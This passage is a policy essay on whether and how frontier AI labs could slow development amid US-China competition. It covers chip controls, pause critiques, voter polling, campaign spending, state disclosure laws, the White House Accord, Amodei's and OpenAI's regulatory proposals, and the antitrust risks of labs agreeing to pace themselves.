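Amodei told CBS News that China was the "toughest dilemma" in slowing AI, because it might carry on while Western companies held back. He added that AI's military uses give countries a very strong incentive to get ahead, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). In his September essay, he warned that a Chinese lead might let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. President Trump opposed any slowdown, saying that "whoever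 wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, in *AI slow down*).

Amodei wanted talks with Beijing, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

Three Chinese researchers made similar objections in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government is unlikely to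 let foreign campaigners slow a company it sees that way.

In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci recommends talking about dangers that both countries share. The New Indian Express reached a similar conclusion from the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues. In that model, a country that is behind stops racing when it sees a catastrophe as harmful enough, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

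In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the idea of a "lead" too vague. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. A small advantage on tests does not win a war, and an overwhelming one could itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought America was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects first.

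The two governments have nevertheless taken a small step. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help if news of a serious accident in one country convinced the other that the danger was real, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI or let either side check what the other is doing.

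Some people doubt that concern about China should decide the matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the story of a race with China benefits the technology executives who tell it. Voters also seem less worried by the objection than officials are. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk from China, though AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

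### How much delay could a lead pay for?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the American lead, but it appears to be large in computing power. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define data centres differently and a count ignores their size. Anthropic, which lobbies for chip controls, also claims a "substantial lead" in computing power for the democracies.

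The lead in models looks much smaller, at just over four months by Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models. That estimate excludes models that developers in either country have not released. In a favourable scenario for 2028, Anthropic hopes stricter policies would give America a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*.

Suppose American labs are four months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese labs keep advancing at the old American pace. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the lead lasts eight months. By then the American labs have made four months' progress instead of eight, a delay of four months. If they stopped completely, the lead would run out in four months and the delay would be the same, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer without increasing the total delay.

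This changes if the followers depend on the leaders. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If half of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying American labs, halving the American labs' speed would slow the Chinese labs to three-quarters of theirs. The four-month lead would then last 16 months, by which time the American labs' progress would have been delayed by eight months. The one-half figure is invented for this example, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real share.

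| American lead | Delay it buys if Chinese labs don't copy | Delay it buys if half their progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |

These figures assume that the American labs use up their whole lead and end level with China, which Amodei doesn't want. He hopes for an extra year or two, so a four-month lead isn't enough even with a lot of copying, but it is enough for the roughly six-week delay Anthropic announced. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

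Chip controls might lengthen American labs' lead over China, giving them more time to slow down. Tarun Chhabra, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that, of the factors governments can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools matters most to whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025). But Beijing cites such controls as evidence of bad faith, so they may also make a joint slowdown less likely.

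### Would a pause just let everyone catch up?

The best-known argument that a pause could make AI more dangerous is Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which predates the current dispute. Belrose expected some countries to stay out of any pause and try to overtake the rest. The least cautious researchers would move to those countries or work there remotely, while companies in the pausing countries would look for loopholes in the rules.

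Belrose also warned that chips would keep improving during a pause while AI software stood still. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could check them. Until then, safety researchers would have had only old models to study.

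This matters more the longer the pause lasts. At the rate Belrose assumed, chips would improve by about 3% during a six-week delay and 15% in six months. But labs' budgets are growing too. If they kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, labs could spend almost twice as much on the first model after a six-month pause as on the last one before it. A pause that covered only training would still let them build data centres for that model.

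In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that supporters of such measures have misjudged the politics, even if they are right about the risks. A national moratorium would also not stop construction in other countries.

In the comments on Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a critic defended a pause as a stopgap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap didn't guarantee a global agreement would follow. She opposed even a global pause, because she feared that a world government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

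Her point about safety research is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2023. Amodei, who also thought a pause made little sense then, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well. Pacing would also let training continue, but more slowly, so researchers would still see new models, and capabilities would be less likely to jump all at once.

Pacing is still vulnerable to the build-up that worried Belrose. Labs that delay a large training run can accumulate chips and keep using AI to improve their methods.

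## Can public pressure produce rules that bind every lab?

A law can slow every lab in a country at once, which no campaign against a single company can do. If officials enforced it, each lab would know that its domestic rivals had to slow down too. Many campaigners therefore think public pressure can end the race only through legislation. By early December 2026, the United States had state laws on disclosure, a voluntary agreement signed at the White House and local fights over data centres, but no law that limited how fast a lab could improve its models.

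### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58% of adults worry the government will not go far enough in regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while 9% put fast development first. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and neither question mentioned a particular law.

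It is harder to tell how much voters care. In David Shor's polling, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In exit polls in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That seems to show more concern, but voters can call many issues major. In a CBS News exit poll (2026), roughly nine in ten said the same about government corruption, and about as many did about the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The 56% also includes people who were thinking of their electricity bills and not of AI escaping human control.

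Democrats won both houses of Congress in that election, and some of them had campaigned against the industry. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to help defeat Republicans, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado made his support for state AI laws central to his House campaign. But only 38% of voters approved of President Trump in early exit polls, so Democrats would probably have done well anyway. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer.

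The election can still lead to new laws if politicians believe the issue of AI helped them win. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and investors paid for campaign groups on both sides. The larger group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports a single national approach to AI. Its affiliated nonprofit opposes state rules and has urged Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With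 AI Industry's Dark Money*.

Public First Action supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Half of the $80 million it raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The best-funded campaign for regulation therefore depends heavily on one of the companies that Congress would regulate.

In the March primaries, Leading the Future spent heavily on candidates who were going to win easily, including almost $750,000 on one Texas Republican, while Public First's network backed candidates in close contests (Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*). Easy wins made Leading the Future look powerful, which could frighten other politicians even if the group never spent money in their races.

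Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's main AI safety law. One of its affiliates spent over $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for the House, while Public First's network supported him. One race can't show that the money decided the result, but politicians who were considering similar laws will have noticed his defeat.

The threat weakened as the general election approached. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million. Dozens of the candidates that Leading the Future backed won, but most of those in competitive races lost, including a Republican senator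 in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The losses give the new Congress less reason to fear the group, although in such a bad year for Republicans they are weak evidence of whether its advertisements worked.

### State laws that demand disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, requires labs to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*.

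Neither law limits how fast labs develop new models. A lab can comply by publishing its framework, testing a model and reporting the results, and still start training the next model the same day. The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI each hour for computing power.

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which prepare for audits without requiring a lab to have one. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for approving independent evaluators. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. These laws could eventually provide the inspectors needed to enforce a speed limit.

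The federal government may block state AI laws. Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over "onerous and excessive" AI rules (Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026)). In March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though it was still a proposal in July.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

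1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It also makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

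The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord covers more of the industry than the labs' own promises did, because in September xAI and Google had not offered to admit outside evaluators. But all four layers concern whether a company controls its models, and none limits how capable the models become or how quickly.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a case over the false claim, but not over the speed of its research.

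The signers and their allies already disagree about what comes next. The accord acknowledges that its measures might one day become law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord may make a binding law less likely.

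Two even weaker international appeals followed in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but he has no power to make them do it.

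### Local limits on data centres

Residents who oppose a data centre can impose costs on the industry without waiting for Congress. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. One blocked site can affect several labs, because they rent computing power from the same suppliers and sometimes from each other.

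But a local ban usually moves a project instead of stopping it, since the developer can try another county, state or country. If a ban does make computing power scarcer, it favours labs that already have plenty. Labs can also still find more efficient methods, and METR was confident that growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

Local opponents also have different aims from people who fear superintelligence. HR NEWS traces their anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. If a company offered to pay for its own power supply and the town accepted, the residents would have what they wanted and the lab could still build its data centre.

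### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- **Risk assessments.** Labs would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would publish serious incidents.
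- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or third parties that it approves, would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could stop its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every lab would have to give independent evaluators about the same access as employees.
- **A waiting period.** A lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
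- **Safety thresholds.** Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. Officials could stop the training or deployment of those that did not.

This is much stricter than the state laws. It would also close a gap in rules that cover only public releases, because a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Amodei would also let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed, saying that Congress should override state laws only on the specific matters a federal law already covers.

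The waiting period is the closest of the five to a speed limit. Suppose a lab trains a better model every six weeks, each model makes research 10% faster, and the rule covers every model. With a 12-week wait, the lab's researchers would always use a model two generations behind the newest and would work about 17% more slowly than without the rule. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would work 75% more slowly. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would slow them by 3% in the first case and 17% in the second.

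Amodei has moved toward stricter rules over the year. Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws until June 2026, when it called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June plan would cover only developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. That would exempt small companies, but it could also exempt a cheap, dangerous model made by a small developer.

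Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still rejects even a pause.

### OpenAI's limits tied to capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor what a model was doing, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals, which a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would need.

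OpenAI's plan does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal on 22 November without saying where the first limit should be or when it should start (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

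OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss gains from training a model to reason step by step. A lab could therefore stop at the limit and still make its model much more capable by improving its reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

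OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, though weaker ones than Amodei's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that in June the company proposed that a federal body evaluate the most capable models without the power to approve or block them, and that Congress override state laws on the same risks. By September OpenAI wanted mandatory federal requirements and supported continued work by the states. It also said that developers should define the conditions for slowing or stopping work on systems they could not adequately protect.

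### Two objections to the labs' proposals

Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't need a law to slow down, since they set the pace themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post in which he challenged them to do so. He also argued there that they already had commercial reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge liability claims. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law, which protects competition, to form a cartel.

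His argument depends on the two companies being far ahead, because a lab with close rivals would still lose its position by slowing down alone. Liability doesn't solve this problem, since a lab that rushes and has no accident pays nothing. Claims will be easier to bring in Europe from 9 December, when strict product liability rules for software, including AI, take effect, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

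Karpf has almost the opposite complaint, that the labs would have too much say over the rules. In September he wrote that Amodei wanted the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carried out, which would give the company an advantage over others. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expected poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the labs they were checking.

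Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this, because it would require evaluators and audits and let officials stop a model. It does not settle who would pay the evaluators or write the safety thresholds. If Congress copied Anthropic's existing practices into law, Anthropic would have little to change while its rivals caught up. That would be unfair to the rivals, but it could make the industry safer. The greater danger is a law so weak that every large lab could comply without slowing down.

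### May the labs agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A deal to improve models more slowly could count as a limit on output. If a court saw it as nothing more than that, a safety argument would be unlikely to make it legal, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026).

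The risk depends on how the slowdown comes about. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four ways in which labs might pause after tests find that a model is dangerous:

| How the labs come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable |
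| Each signs with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Some, though independent and objective tests would help their defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Public pressure can therefore bring about a slowdown in two legally safe ways, by persuading each lab to decide on its own or by leading to legislation. Many campaigners want labs to promise to stop if their rivals do, but that is legally riskier because such an offer is close to proposing a deal. Nine days after the four leaders backed pacing, news outlets reported a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow down, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The leaders' public posts are weak evidence of an agreement because they named no date or speed.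 But the case may make executives more careful about what they promise in public.

Sacks's own advice runs into this problem. In a single post, he told the two companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust relief and suggested that they "agree not to build" superintelligence.

Lawyers disagree about how courts would treat a slowdown for safety. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition and increase output in the end. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the labs hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

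A 1978 Supreme Court precedent counts against the labs. The court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason to restrict competition. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, thought this ruling might prevent courts from weighing AI safety against reduced competition.

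AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed one, though many wanted official guidance. Some warned that industries had previously used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that genuine work on safety was already legal.

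The disagreement comes partly from treating different kinds of cooperation as the same. Labs can probably warn each other about an attack or share a safety test without an antitrust exemption, much as companies already share information about hackers. Agreeing on release dates or the speed of research is much riskier legally. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research but doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending it to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger.

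Guidance would be quicker. aicentral noted in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In September a Justice Department official offered to meet any lab with a concern. But guidance mainly describes what the agencies themselves will do, so customers could still sue. It would not help abroad either. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no one the labs could ask for a similar waiver.

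Even a full exemption would only allow the labs to agree. Any of them could still refuse to join, or leave once the others had slowed down.

### Which rules would make defecting pointless?

In the two-lab example, a lab that races while its rival is careful gets 4 instead of 3. Suppose a regulator sometimes catches such a lab and blocks its model, leaving it with nothing. The lab then does better on average by being careful if the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%. If the prize for racing rises from 4 to 10, the chance has to exceed 70%. Blocking a model takes away the whole prize, however large, whereas a fixed fine deters less as the prize grows.

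| Rule or proposal | Does it limit speed? | What happens to a lab that defects |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | It breaks no rule by speeding up |
| White House Accord | No | It breaks no promise by speeding up |
| Local data-centre limits | Only through computing power | It builds somewhere else |
| Sacks's voluntary slowdown | Only if a lab chooses | It gains, unless it causes harm and has to pay |
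| OpenAI's common limits | Yes, at each threshold | OpenAI does not say |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, through the wait and the thresholds | Officials can stop its training or release |

Of these, only Amodei's principles would remove most of what a lab gains by defecting, and only if Congress gave a regulator the staff and independence to use its powers. A lab would breach the waiting period internally, so the rule would depend on evaluators who could see which models the researchers were using. OpenAI's limits could work similarly if a government enforced them and used a measure that labs could not easily get around. Without a government, they would be an agreement between competitors, which carries legal risk.

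An American law would not bind Chinese developers. It would still remove the gain from defecting among the labs that now lead the race.

Trump, who has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, can also veto any such bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but until he leaves office in 2029 they will need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.
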